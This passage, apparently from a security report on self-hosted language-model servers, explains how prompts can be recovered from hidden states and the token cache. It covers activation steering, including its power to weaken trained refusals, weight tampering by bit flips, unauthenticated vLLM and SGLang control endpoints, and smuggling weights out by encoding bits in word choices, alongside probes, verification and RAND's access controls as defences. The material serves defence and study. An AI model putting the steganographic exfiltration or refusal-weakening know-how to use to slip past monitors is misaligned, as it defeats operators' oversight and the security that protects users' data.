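4. Each step of gradient descent, the standard training method, can stretch or bend the space of possible weights, but it cannot flatten a region with volume into a set without any. Training therefore does not make the prompts collide.

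The proof requires smooth activation functions and training steps of limited size. Someone could still deliberately build a model with collisions, for instance by giving two tokens identical starting vectors.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the text of a prompt from a model's hidden states. It needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every token position in one layer. Each state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so the algorithm can try candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first state, keep that token, and move on to the second. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so recovering a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million trials, even though there are roughly 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length.

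The researchers first looked for collisions by comparing the final states of 100,000 prompts in pairs, about 5 billion comparisons for each model, and found none. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. In the recovery test, SipIt reconstructed all 100 prompts on GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average. It also recovered 50 ten-token prompts from compressed versions of two larger models, though Llama-3.1-8B took about nine minutes on average.

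An outside test supports the result. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) ran the published code on 100 ten-token prompts and recovered every one, at 0.65 seconds per token. At its most thorough setting, their own slower method recovered 97.5 per cent of prompts exactly. Its mistakes were also detectable, because the reconstructed states stopped matching the real ones after a wrong token. An intruder could therefore tell which recovered texts to trust without seeing the originals.

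*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) later qualified the claim. Typical language models are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, it points out, because components such as normalization can map different numbers to the same result. They are invertible only for restricted inputs, such as real text. This matters little to Dana, since her employees type real text.

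Rounding could matter more, because the proof does not cover numbers stored at low precision. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after compressing the weights to 4 bits each. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) instead compressed the activations, and found no collisions at 8 bits but some at 4. A few collisions would make some prompts ambiguous, but the rest could still be recovered.

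The published recovery tests used short prompts, and SipIt needs a state for every token. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. But anyone with the model and a single state can still check a guessed prompt by running it and comparing the resulting state with the one they have.

### Whether noise can protect stored activations

An operator can add random noise to activations before storing them, trading some usefulness for privacy. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested 1,536 settings of one common kind, Gaussian noise, on activations from a single layer. No setting kept the activations even moderately useful while giving moderate privacy against an attacker who adapts to the noise.

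In an experiment on the model Mistral-7B, how well noise protected the model's internal states depended on what the attacker knew. One attacker tried to pick the right text from 500 candidates by finding the closest match. It succeeded 93 to 95 per cent of the time against simple noise, but only 7 per cent against noise aimed at the most revealing directions. An attacker who knew the shape of that noise could discount those directions, and succeeded every time. Bell also found a form of noise that stopped every attacker in the tests, but it left the states of little use. A company that keeps activation records should therefore protect and delete them as it would users' messages.

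The company should also be careful about sending these records to outside auditors or support staff. *Your Model Is Leaking* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that exported activation records can carry hidden data that their recipients have no permission to see.

### The token cache

The key-value (KV) cache is easier to steal than most activations because the server keeps it. For each token processed, the cache stores two vectors per layer, a key and a value, which the model uses to generate later tokens. It can grow to tens or hundreds of gigabytes, so some services move it to other machines or to storage.

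*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that services almost always store and move the cache unencrypted, because encryption would slow down the answers. It adds that even services using confidential computing may put the cache outside the protected memory for speed. A customer who checks the server by remote attestation could therefore still expose employees' questions to the cloud provider's staff, unless the customer also knows where the software keeps its cache.

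The researchers tried to recover 1,000 real chatbot prompts from the caches of seven models. Their most successful attack, which works much like SipIt, runs candidate tokens through a local copy of the model and keeps the one whose cache entry matches most closely. It needs the cache from only one layer. Results depended heavily on whether the attacker's weights matched the server's. The scores measure similarity in meaning, and 1 is a perfect match.

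| Attacker's copy of the model | Similarity of recovered text to the original |
|---|---|
| The same weights (five models) | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| The public model from which the target was fine-tuned | 0.26 to 0.89, depending on the layer |
| A different model | Below 0.1 |

For these results, the researchers calibrated the attack by feeding known text to the model and observing the cache, which an operator could do easily. Without calibration, scores for the five exact matches ranged from 0.45 to 0.92. A cruder attack loads a stolen cache into the model and asks it to repeat the previous content. It scored 0.58 on average, so it recovered much of the meaning but often not the exact words.

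Luo and colleagues propose a defence that scrambles each block of the cache with secret matrices and a random shuffle. They report that it reduces recovered text to noise and mostly adds less than 1 per cent to response time. The defence assumes that the attacker cannot see the server's working memory. It could protect a cache in outside storage, but it presumably would not stop Dana if she can attach a debugger to the inference server and read the matrices there.

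A shared cache can also leak text to people with no operator access. Many services reuse cached entries when two users' prompts begin with the same words. *CachePrune* (2026) explains that an attacker can submit a guess at someone else's prompt and see whether the server reuses a cached entry. An attacker who knows the wording of a standard form and lacks only one name would need far fewer guesses than one who knows nothing about the prompt. Luo and colleagues doubt that the attack is practical, because servers often cache 16 tokens at a time and there are about 10⁸⁰ possible blocks of that size, but that figure treats all blocks as equally likely. Giving each user a separate cache stops the leak but loses much of the speed gained from sharing.

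### Why operators read internals

Engineers sometimes need internal readings to find faults that do not show up in ordinary logs. If faulty hardware or software corrupts part of the token cache, the server may keep running but give bad answers. *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a random sample of the cache for corruption. When it checked 128 of 1,024 slots per round, it needed 37 rounds to have a 99 per cent chance of finding one corrupted slot.

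Instruments that read a running model can also slow it down. In the same work, taking a reading on one call in 64 reduced the work the server completed by 3.9 per cent, which was within the measurement noise. Reading one call in 16 reduced it by 19.6 per cent. An operator might therefore leave light sampling on and use detailed readings only while investigating a fault.

Researchers read activations to learn how models produce their answers. Operators can also detect misuse by running small classifiers, called probes, on the activations. The simplest kind scores each token by multiplying each of its activations by a learned weight and adding up the results. It then averages the scores and flags the request if the average exceeds a threshold. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation.

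Google has deployed probes in Gemini, its main family of AI models, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Averaging scores across a whole input worked badly when the input was long, because thousands of harmless tokens could outweigh one harmful passage. The researchers selected a probe that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result.

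The error measure was a weighted mix of false alarms and missed attacks, and it gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. This weighting is sensible because attacks are rare. If 100 of a million daily requests were attacks and a probe wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms.

By that measure, the best probes classified the requests about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the probe for the clear cases and Flash for the uncertain 8 per cent gave a lower error than using either alone, though the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues also describe a combination that beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost.

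The probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who kept adjusting their requests until one got through. Kramár and colleagues cite other researchers who argue that such attacks may be impossible to stop. Operators should therefore use probes alongside other controls, such as suspending accounts that repeatedly trigger alarms.

When a probe reads a model's own output, rerunning the same request may also not produce the same activations. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested the effect of changing only the number of requests a server processed together. In a common 16-bit number format, small rounding differences led the model to choose different words, and a quarter of the test cases had diverged by the twentieth token, compared with none when the model used 32-bit numbers. An investigator who reruns a flagged conversation might therefore not reproduce the alarm.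 The server could save the probe's score during the original run, which would reveal much less than saving the activations.

### Changing an answer by changing activations

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give an example of steering with NNsight, a software library for reading and changing activations. The library can run experiments on the researcher's own machine or through NDIF, a shared research service. The example uses Llama-3.1-8B, a model with public weights:

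1. The researcher enters the prompt "The truth is the".
2. The model computes normally until it reaches layer 16, counting from zero. Part of this layer computes thousands of numbers, called neurons, and multiplies them by a matrix.
3. Just before the multiplication, the researcher's code sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 to 10 at the position of the last token.
4. The remaining layers continue from the altered numbers, and the model's next word is "lie" instead of "truth".

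The write takes one line of code. The example shows that a small change can be enough to invert a statement. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use it to demonstrate their software, so it doesn't show that the same neurons would invert other statements.

Changing a neuron's value from a to 10 adds (10 − a) times one column of the matrix to the layer's output. The example therefore works by adding three vectors to the model's activations. Steering often adds a single chosen vector directly:

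h' = h + αv

An operator can steer a running model by replacing h, the hidden state at one layer and one token position, with h' = h + αv before the next layer receives it. The steering vector v has the same length as h and represents a direction, such as more formal writing. Researchers often compute v by averaging the model's activations on each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. The number α sets the strength. Zero changes nothing, a negative value pushes the opposite way, and too large a value usually produces nonsense. If h is (2, −1, 4), v is (0, 1, −1) and α is 3, then h' is (2, 2, 1). Real hidden states have thousands of entries.

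Such writes can also weaken the refusals that developers have trained into a model.

A change to activations normally affects one request. To steer every answer, Dana would have to leave code in the server that repeats the change each time, and removing that code would end the effect. The token cache is a possible exception, because the change also alters the keys and values that the model computes afterward. If the server reuses them, the change could partly affect a later request.

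### Changing weights, and checking them

A change to the weights in memory affects every later request, from any user, until the server reloads the original file. If someone changes the stored file, the change also survives a restart.

Changing one bit in a model's weights can be enough to ruin the model. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed this without a debug interface, using a hardware weakness called Rowhammer. A program that reads certain rows of memory very rapidly can disturb the electrical charge in nearby rows and flip bits there. The attack flipped bits in the weights of five image-recognition models on an NVIDIA A6000 GPU. In the worst case, one model's accuracy at naming what was in a picture fell from 80 per cent to 0.02 per cent.

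The effect of a flip depends on which bit it changes. The models stored each weight as a 16-bit number with five exponent bits. Changing the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary small weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. This distorts everything the model computes from that weight. Flips in the bits that hold a weight's finer digits had almost no effect.

The accuracy figures are the worst of 50 attempts on each model, since the attacker could not choose which weight to hit. With one of the bits, the worst of eight attempts already removed over 99 per cent of a model's accuracy on average. The attacker also had to share the GPU with the victim, and error-correcting memory (ECC), which repairs single flipped bits, had to be off. Turning ECC on slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent. ECC no longer looks like a sufficient defence, because *GPUThor*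 (2026) reports up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier GPU attacks and concludes that ECC does not make these GPUs secure. An operator with write access could choose the exact weight to change, and would not need repeated attempts, a shared GPU or disabled ECC.

Integrity checks can detect altered weights. The developer computes a hash of the weights file and signs it. Before loading the file, the server computes the hash again and refuses to load it if the hashes differ or the signature is invalid. This catches a changed file but not a bit that flips in memory after loading, so the server also has to keep checking the weights it is using. Lin and colleagues list checksums among the defences other researchers have proposed for this. If the server compresses the weights as it loads them, it needs a reference value for the compressed version, because the hash of the original file will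 no longer match.

Someone who can write to the server's memory may also be able to change the reference value or switch off the check, so a separate machine should hold the value and compare the results. A fixed set of test questions would reveal a collapse like the one in GPUHammer, but could easily miss a change that affected only a few topics. Checks on the weights would also miss steering and edits to the system prompt, because neither changes the weights.

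The table compares the four kinds of state on the payroll company's server.

| State | What reading it gives | What changing it does | How long a change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A working copy of the model | Alters the answers to all users, or makes the model useless | Until the server reloads the original file, or until someone replaces the file if that was changed |
| Activations | The user's text, given the weights and a state for every token; signs of misuse or faults | Alters the answer to one request | Usually one request, unless code repeats the change |
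| Token cache | The user's text, given matching or closely related weights | Alters later answers that use the cached entries | Until the server discards those entries |
| Configuration | The system prompt, the settings and any passwords in them | Gives the model new instructions, or makes the server load different weights | Until someone restores the old settings |

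## Debug and administration interfaces in model-serving software

Many inference servers accept new weights through a web request, often on the same port that receives users' prompts, so changing the weights of a running model does not require a debugger.

Developers built this function mainly for reinforcement learning. The model answers a batch of prompts, a program scores the answers, and a second program, the trainer, adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The adjusted model should answer the next batch, so the trainer may send new weights to the server many times a day. Restarting the server for each update would waste much of the day.

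Other functions exist because a large model does not fit in one GPU's memory. The server divides the model among worker processes, often on several machines, and these processes have to accept commands and data from one another. Engineers also need to profile a slow server to see which operations take the most time, and to clear the token cache after a weight update, because entries computed with the old weights no longer match the model.

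### One weight update, from trainer to server

Suppose the payroll company trains its assistant this way on vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server. vLLM's current security guide, *Security*, lists the web requests involved. An update takes roughly the following steps, each of which requires an identity check.

1. **Connection.** The trainer calls `/init_weight_transfer_engine` to set up a channel between itself and the workers. The server should check that the caller is the trainer. The trainer should check that only its own servers join the channel, since it might otherwise send the weights to a stranger.
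2. **Pause.** The trainer calls `/pause`, usually so that no answer starts under the old weights and finishes under the new ones. The server should check the caller again, because anyone who can pause it can shut down the service.
3. **Announcement.** The trainer calls `/update_weights` to start the replacement. The server should check both who is calling and whether that caller may change the model.
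4. **Transfer.** The numbers travel over the channel, and each worker writes its share into GPU memory. The workers should check that the data came from the trainer and that nobody altered it on the way.
5. **Resumption.** The trainer calls `/resume`. Without a check here, someone else could restart the model when only part of it is new.

vLLM makes none of these checks itself. The web requests work without a key even if the operator has set one, and the project describes all traffic between machines as insecure by default. The company has to supply every check through the way it builds its network.

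### What vLLM's API key covers

The operator of a vLLM server can set an API key, a secret that clients include with each request. The key protects only paths that begin with `/v1`, `/v2` or `/inference`.

| Function | Example paths | Needs the key | When the server offers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions and answers | `/v1/chat/completions` | Yes | By default |
| Loading an adapter | `/v1/load_lora_adapter` | Yes | Only if the operator turns on two settings |
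| Other routes to the model | `/invocations`, `/classify` | No | By default, if the model supports the task |
| Control of the running model | `/pause`, `/abort_requests`, `/update_weights` | No | On any server that generates text |
| Profiling | `/start_profile` | No | Only if the operator configures profiling |
| Development | `/server_info`, `/reset_prefix_cache`, `/collective_rpc` | No | Only in development mode |

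The path `/invocations` exists for compatibility with SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, and exposes the same functions as the protected paths. A person without the key can therefore use the model by sending requests to `/invocations` instead.

The key also does not separate users from administrators. If the company lets the server load adapters (small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves) while it runs, any employee whose program holds the key for querying the model can load one. vLLM advises operators to use a proxy or network rules to restrict adapter loading to trusted administrators.

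Setting the environment variable `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE=1` turns on vLLM's development mode, which adds the most powerful endpoint, `/collective_rpc`. This endpoint makes the workers run a method that the caller names. The workers hold the weights and the token cache, so a caller could probably read or change either. The vLLM project calls this endpoint "extremely dangerous" and tells operators never to use development mode in production.

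Operators can also install plugins that add new paths. vLLM loads only the plugins the operator names, but it does not check for conflicting paths, so a faulty or malicious plugin can silently replace a protected path with its own version.

The guide lists `/inference/v1/generate` as protected by the key, but also includes it among the paths an attacker could use without credentials. Operators who depend on that path should test whether it requires the key in the version they run.

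### Ports that must stay on a private network

vLLM can open a second port for gRPC, a protocol that programs use to call functions in one another. It has no authentication or encryption, and it is off unless the operator asks for it. In the edition of vLLM's *Security* for version 0.26.0, this port only generated text. The current edition adds a control service that can pause the model, put it to sleep and start weight updates that the operator has configured. A firewall rule that seemed adequate for the older version may now expose much more.

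The workers communicate through PyTorch Distributed, part of the PyTorch machine-learning library. Its developers left out authorization for speed, so it accepts connections from anywhere, and it sends messages unencrypted. One component listens on all of a machine's network interfaces by default, and vLLM can start it even when the whole model runs on a single machine. An operator who binds the API port to the local machine could therefore still have another port open that she did not request.

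Machines that share a token cache also send it over unprotected connections. Anyone who can read that traffic and has a copy of the model could use the methods in the previous section to try to recover employees' questions.

vLLM saves compiled code and settings in cache directories and later loads them without checking their integrity. Some of the file formats can contain code, so anyone who can write to those directories may also be able to run programs with the server's permissions.

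### The SGLang advisory of July 2026

SGLang is another open-source inference server. On 30 July 2026, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published advisory VU#281278 on six vulnerabilities in SGLang. Three of them affect the functions this section describes.

*CVE-2026-15978* (CERT/CC, 2026) covers a flaw that let anyone who could reach an affected server make it send out all of the model's weights if the operator had set no API key. The flaw was in the kind of transfer channel that reinforcement learning uses. The record lists all versions through 0.5.15 as affected and classes the flaw as missing authentication for a critical function. CISA added a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 to the record, and noted on 31 July that a demonstration of the attack existed and that attackers could automate it.

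The second flaw was in a page that reports information about the server. SGLang has a separate key for administrators, which is a better design than one key for everyone. But if the operator set only that key, the page returned API keys and details of the server's encryption key file. This could have given others access to the administrative functions that the operator had tried to protect.

The third flaw let an attacker run code on the server through the function that loads new weights from a model repository. SGLang could fall back to reading weights in pickle, a Python format for saved objects. CERT/CC explains in an earlier notice that a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding each object as well as data, and that Python executes those instructions when it opens the file. A trainer allowed to load weights in this format can therefore also run programs on the server, which is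 more access than an operator would expect to grant.

Two of the other three flaws also allowed code execution, though one of them required an optional diagnostic feature. The third let a request read local files and reach internal services.

CERT/CC reported that it had tried and failed to coordinate with SGLang's maintainers and that no patch was available. *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (CERT/CC, 2026) reports that the maintainers had also not responded in May about three other flaws. Cullen (2026), who wrote CERT/CC's mid-July notice on a further SGLang flaw, had received no statement from the project either.

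The maintainers had started replacing pickle with msgpack, a format that holds only data, according to both July notices, but pickle was still the default. According to GitLab, the maintainers never answered the person who reported an earlier flaw in the weight-update code, but version 0.5.4 fixed it.

It is less clear what they have fixed since July. Action1's *CVE-2026-15969*, a notice from a company that sells patching software, describes an update that resolves the July flaws and urges customers to install the latest version. CERT/CC's advisory, last revised on the day it was published, names no fixed version. Before relying on an update, an operator should confirm in SGLang's release notes that it fixes each flaw. Until then, CERT/CC advises keeping the server off untrusted networks, disabling unused functions and turning off pickle for messages between the server's processes.

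### Ray's open dashboard

Some companies run vLLM on Ray, a system that spreads Python programs across a group of machines. Ray's developers designed its dashboard, the web interface for managing those machines, without authentication because they assumed a firewall would protect it. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) gives this as an example of software that relies on the operator to isolate it. The paper also cites ShadowRay, a campaign that the security company Oligo reported in 2024, in which attackers exploited Ray's cluster interface on AI systems.

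According to Ray's security model, anyone with access to a Ray cluster can run any code on any machine in it. vLLM follows this model and treats the whole cluster as equally trusted. When vLLM runs across several machines on Ray, its newer launching code copies almost every environment variable from the main process to the workers. These can include cloud storage keys and tokens for downloading models, which other programs running under the same account may then be able to read.

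An operator can list environment variables that vLLM should not copy. She has to remember to add each new secret to the list, so keeping secrets out of the main process's environment is safer.

### How many model services are exposed

*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the most widely cited count of exposed model services, 320,102. The count comes from searching FOFA, a commercial index of internet-connected services, for the typical ports and page titles of 15 software frameworks, as of 20 April 2025. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine, accounted for 155,423 results. The total also includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks and 4,526 pages from FastAPI, a general tool for building web services, so some results may not be model services.

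Hou and colleagues then took a random sample from each framework and sent it requests from the framework's documentation, without credentials.

| Framework | Services found | Sample | Answered without credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 384 | 80.5% |
| Jupyter Notebook | 24,531 | 379 | 14.0% |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 362 | 2.8% |
| Ray Serve | 365 | 188 | 0.5% |

They give no overall share, but weighting their results by the number of services found suggests that about 43 per cent were open across the 13 frameworks they tested. About 94 per cent of those open services were Ollama. A server that did not answer may have required a password, been offline or offered different paths, so the low figure for vLLM is not good evidence that its operators set keys. More than 40 per cent of all the services used unencrypted HTTP, which would let an eavesdropper read any key a client sent.

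The Ollama count is probably much too high as an estimate of machines. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the whole IPv4 internet for Ollama every day for a year and counted only addresses that gave a valid answer. They found 10,473 on the first day, in February 2025. The number peaked at 16,821, about a ninth of Hou and colleagues' figure, on 25 April, five days after the FOFA count.

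Hou and colleagues counted services in an index, and in one case 6,206 of these shared two addresses. An index can also keep entries for servers that have since moved. Xu and colleagues saw 152,137 different addresses over the year, 26.4 per cent of them on only one day. Their daily count better indicates how many machines an intruder could reach at one time, though a scan from a single location can miss some. If the FOFA figure for Ollama is too high, the 43 per cent figure is also too high.

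Even the lower count is concerning, because Ollama has no built-in authentication and its interface lets callers copy, create and delete models as well as query them. The number of exposed servers also rose by about 53 per cent over the year.

Owners seldom upgraded vulnerable servers. Xu and colleagues picked five known vulnerabilities and followed the addresses that ran a vulnerable version. Depending on the vulnerability, between 0.43 and 2.90 per cent of those addresses later ran an upgraded version. The average version improved mainly because new servers replaced old ones.

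### What visitors to a decoy asked for

Hammouchi and Lenzini built InferD, a honeypot that imitates Ollama, vLLM and a dozen other AI services. It answers every request with a prepared response and never runs a model or a visitor's code. In eight weeks between May and July 2026, it recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, the first within hours of the honeypot going online. Most visitors were only checking what was available. About 71 per cent of the addresses sent a single request, and 64 per cent of all requests were for the front page or the list of models.

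Three addresses sent 601 more serious requests to an imitation of LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests on to many AI providers and so holds keys for them. LiteLLM has an administrative function that tests an outside tool by starting a program named in the request. The senders used it to deliver a program that would have searched the machine for credentials, including the environment variables of every running process. A second version, which supported more cloud systems, arrived three days later. The stolen data would have come back in the server's ordinary reply, so monitoring for unusual outgoing connections could have missed it.

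Hammouchi and Lenzini studied one decoy in one place and make no claim about how common such attacks are. No visitor tried any of the false credentials or carried out a longer session with the imitation tools. They note that a skilled attacker could recognise the decoy by asking a question that needs reasoning. However, the record shows that somebody was developing a tool to exploit a connection test, a feature that an operator might well regard as harmless.

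### Who should supply the isolation

The maintainers of this software argue that operators must isolate it, much as GDB's developers leave users to protect its connections. Worker processes exchange data constantly while they compute an answer, and checking every message would slow them down. A company also usually has its own system for identifying staff, which a proxy can apply to any server behind it. According to an unofficial copy of a GitHub discussion, one reviewer of an SGLang security fix thought the flaws were less severe than their published descriptions suggested, because inference servers typically run on a "private/guarded network".

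Critics reply that most operators keep the settings in the installation instructions. Ollama accepts only local connections when a user installs it directly, but the standard command for its official Docker container opens it to every network interface. Antiproof's *three rces in sglang* says that SGLang's code also listens locally by default, but the official installation examples open it to the network. Hammouchi and Lenzini regard exposure as the predictable result. Hou and colleagues want developers to require authentication for sensitive functions even in local testing.

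The low rate of repairs supports the critics, since owners who do not install updates are unlikely to build an isolated network. The public scans cannot show whether the same is true of companies, because many exposed Ollama servers may belong to hobbyists and the scans, like Rapid7's, did not reach inside company networks.

The argument from speed is convincing for traffic between workers but weak for administrative requests. A trainer makes only a handful of these per update, so checking a key each time would add almost no delay. vLLM's developers already keep development mode, profiling and plugins off by default. They could similarly restrict `/update_weights` by requiring an administrator's key, although existing training programs would then need a small change.

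### A minimal safe arrangement

The payroll company can make its vLLM server reasonably safe without waiting for better defaults:

1. The firewall blocks every port on the server from outside, including those that PyTorch opens. Employees' requests can reach the API port only through a proxy.
2. The proxy checks each employee's own credential and passes on only the exact paths that employees need, such as `/v1/chat/completions`. Allowing everything under `/v1` could let them load adapters.
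3. The trainer uses a separate entrance to the proxy, which accepts only the trainer's certificate and passes on only the requests for weight updates. If the company does no training on this server, the proxy blocks those requests altogether.
4. The trainer and the workers share a network that no other machine can join.
5. Development mode, profiling, adapter loading and the gRPC port stay off.
6. The server loads weights only from a format that cannot contain code, and only its own account can write to its cache directories.

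vLLM recommends the proxy, the firewall and the isolated network. The trainer's certificate supplies the check on the caller that vLLM leaves out. The transfer itself is still unauthenticated, so its safety depends on keeping other machines off the network in step 4.

Dana should test the access controls from an employee's laptop with an ordinary credential. Requests to `/invocations` and `/is_paused`, which only reports the server's status, should both fail. She should repeat the test after each upgrade, because a new version may add paths or ports.

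None of this stops an intruder who takes over the trainer itself, so the company has to control logins to the trainer at least as strictly as access to the server.

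## How AI companies restrict staff access to model weights

The weights of a leading AI model are expensive to produce and cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organization RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimates that a thief could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens. But many of a company's staff need the weights to train, test and debug the model. Any of them, or an intruder using their accounts, could copy the weights.

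### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. These range from guessing passwords and exploiting out-of-date software to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. Most have precedents. The experts scored how likely each method was to work for five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. They judged eight of the methods feasible for states but not for criminals or insiders.

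RAND described five security levels (SL1 to SL5), one for each class of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Demands on people | Demands on access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups of staff have access, and the system logs it | No special interface |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | The whole development team may have access, using hardware security keys | Weights stay encrypted on servers, never on laptops |
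| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Caps of 20 to 100 people, depending on the kind of access; background checks | Even authorized staff cannot read the weights directly |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | No one or two people can reach the machines without further approval | Special hardware accepts only simple requests, and very little data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Everyone works under supervision | An isolated network, or a tamper-proof device that cannot output the weights |

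RAND's Security Level 2 (SL2) does not cover threats from insiders, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and did not say which level any particular model needs.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more about each higher level. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number of people with access to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

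### Using weights without being able to copy them

SL3 is the level that most affects engineers who debug models. Anyone who can read the weights can copy them, so RAND would take direct read access away from everyone. It notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of how models produce their answers) fails this test because it gives full access to the weights. A company could let its staff work in one of three other ways:

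1. **Reviewed functions.** A researcher can call only functions that the security team has approved. One might take an input and return the results of the model's last layer.
2. **A slow exit.** A researcher can run any code she likes on the machine that holds the weights, but the machine limits how much data she can take out.
3. **An isolated room.** A researcher can work freely on a computer with no outside connections, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

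Making reviewed functions safe is harder than it sounds. If a function returns any one weight the caller chooses, the caller can get all the weights by calling it repeatedly. A function that returns only a score can leak just as much if the caller can write the scoring rule, because the caller can make the score equal to a weight.

Staff can therefore use an ordinary debugger only with a slow exit or in an isolated room. With a slow exit, Dana could attach one to a frozen inference server and read what she needed on the machine itself, but she could not take a full memory dump back to her desk. RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to have access with a slow exit and at most 50 to have access to an isolated room. It also suggests that at most 20 people be able to copy the weights, and that several people, including a senior executive, consent to each full copy.

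### How long a copy takes

A limit on outgoing bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave a system, works because weights are large. If a model has one trillion weights and the company stores each in one byte, a complete copy is 8 trillion bits. Dividing that by the connection speed gives the time needed to send it.

| Outgoing speed | Full copy | Copy compressed to 4 bits per weight | A quarter of the compressed copy |
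|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 5 days | 28 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 46 days | 12 days |

RAND recommends planning for thieves to compress the weights, because models still perform decently with 4-bit weights. Partial theft matters because many large models consist of sub-networks, called experts, and use only some of them for each token. RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. It advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of the model's size in memory.

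RAND's limits are much stricter than those in the table. At SL4, it recommends that hardware cap the data leaving a protected site each year at about 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For the model above, that is 50 GB a year, or an average of about 13 kilobits a second. At that rate, a full copy would take 20 years and a useful tenth of it would take two.

RAND's figures for limiting the gradual removal of weights at SL3 are inconsistent. It gives 1 per cent of the weights a year as an example of a total limit, but also suggests a monthly quota of 1 GB per researcher and gives 50 accounts as an example of a maximum. If all 50 used their full quotas, 600 GB, or 60 per cent of the model, would leave in a year. One dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to take a tenth of the weights, enough to be useful, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months.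 A company that uses quotas therefore also needs a total limit.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A public chatbot could not run under the SL4 limit of 50 GB a year, which allows about 68,000 answers a day from each protected site if an average answer takes up 2 kilobytes. RAND's experts heatedly debated such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. Both views may be partly right, since a limit that suits a research cluster may be useless on a server that answers the public.

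Someone who controls a server running a language model could hide the model's weights in its answers. A language model usually chooses each token at random from several plausible ones. Where "big" and "large" would do equally well, the server could write "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. The answers would look normal, but an accomplice posing as a customer would collect and decode them.

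Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose a defence in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A second computer, which the attacker must not control, reruns some of the prompts with the same weights and random numbers and checks whether the server produced the expected tokens. Because rounding can change the output of even an uncompromised server, the researchers measured how much normal runs vary and flagged tokens that this variation could not explain.

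On a model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the information an attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5 per cent, with a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent. This slows theft more than 200-fold, so a copy that would have taken 9 days would take about five years. The tests covered only open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since built a prototype of a related system. According to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, the prototype runs on its production servers and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. As part of this work, Anthropic began cryptographically signing all token traffic inside its systems. The signatures have revealed one harmless fault.

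A customer can also train another model on the answers of a company's model, which is called distillation. This produces an imitation without copying the weights, and it requires no access to the server. RAND recommends limiting queries per account and looking for unusual patterns across accounts, since one attacker may open hundreds.

In July 2026, RAND extended its framework to cover algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal these insights and proposes five further levels. Limits on data do not protect insights that an employee can remember and pass on in a short conversation or a few lines of code. The main defence is therefore compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the part they need. This also affects debugging, because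 an engineer who can inspect a whole training system can learn how all of it works.

### What the companies have described

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Company devices run only approved programs. Changes to the code that protects the weights need cryptographic signatures, and some need additional reviews.

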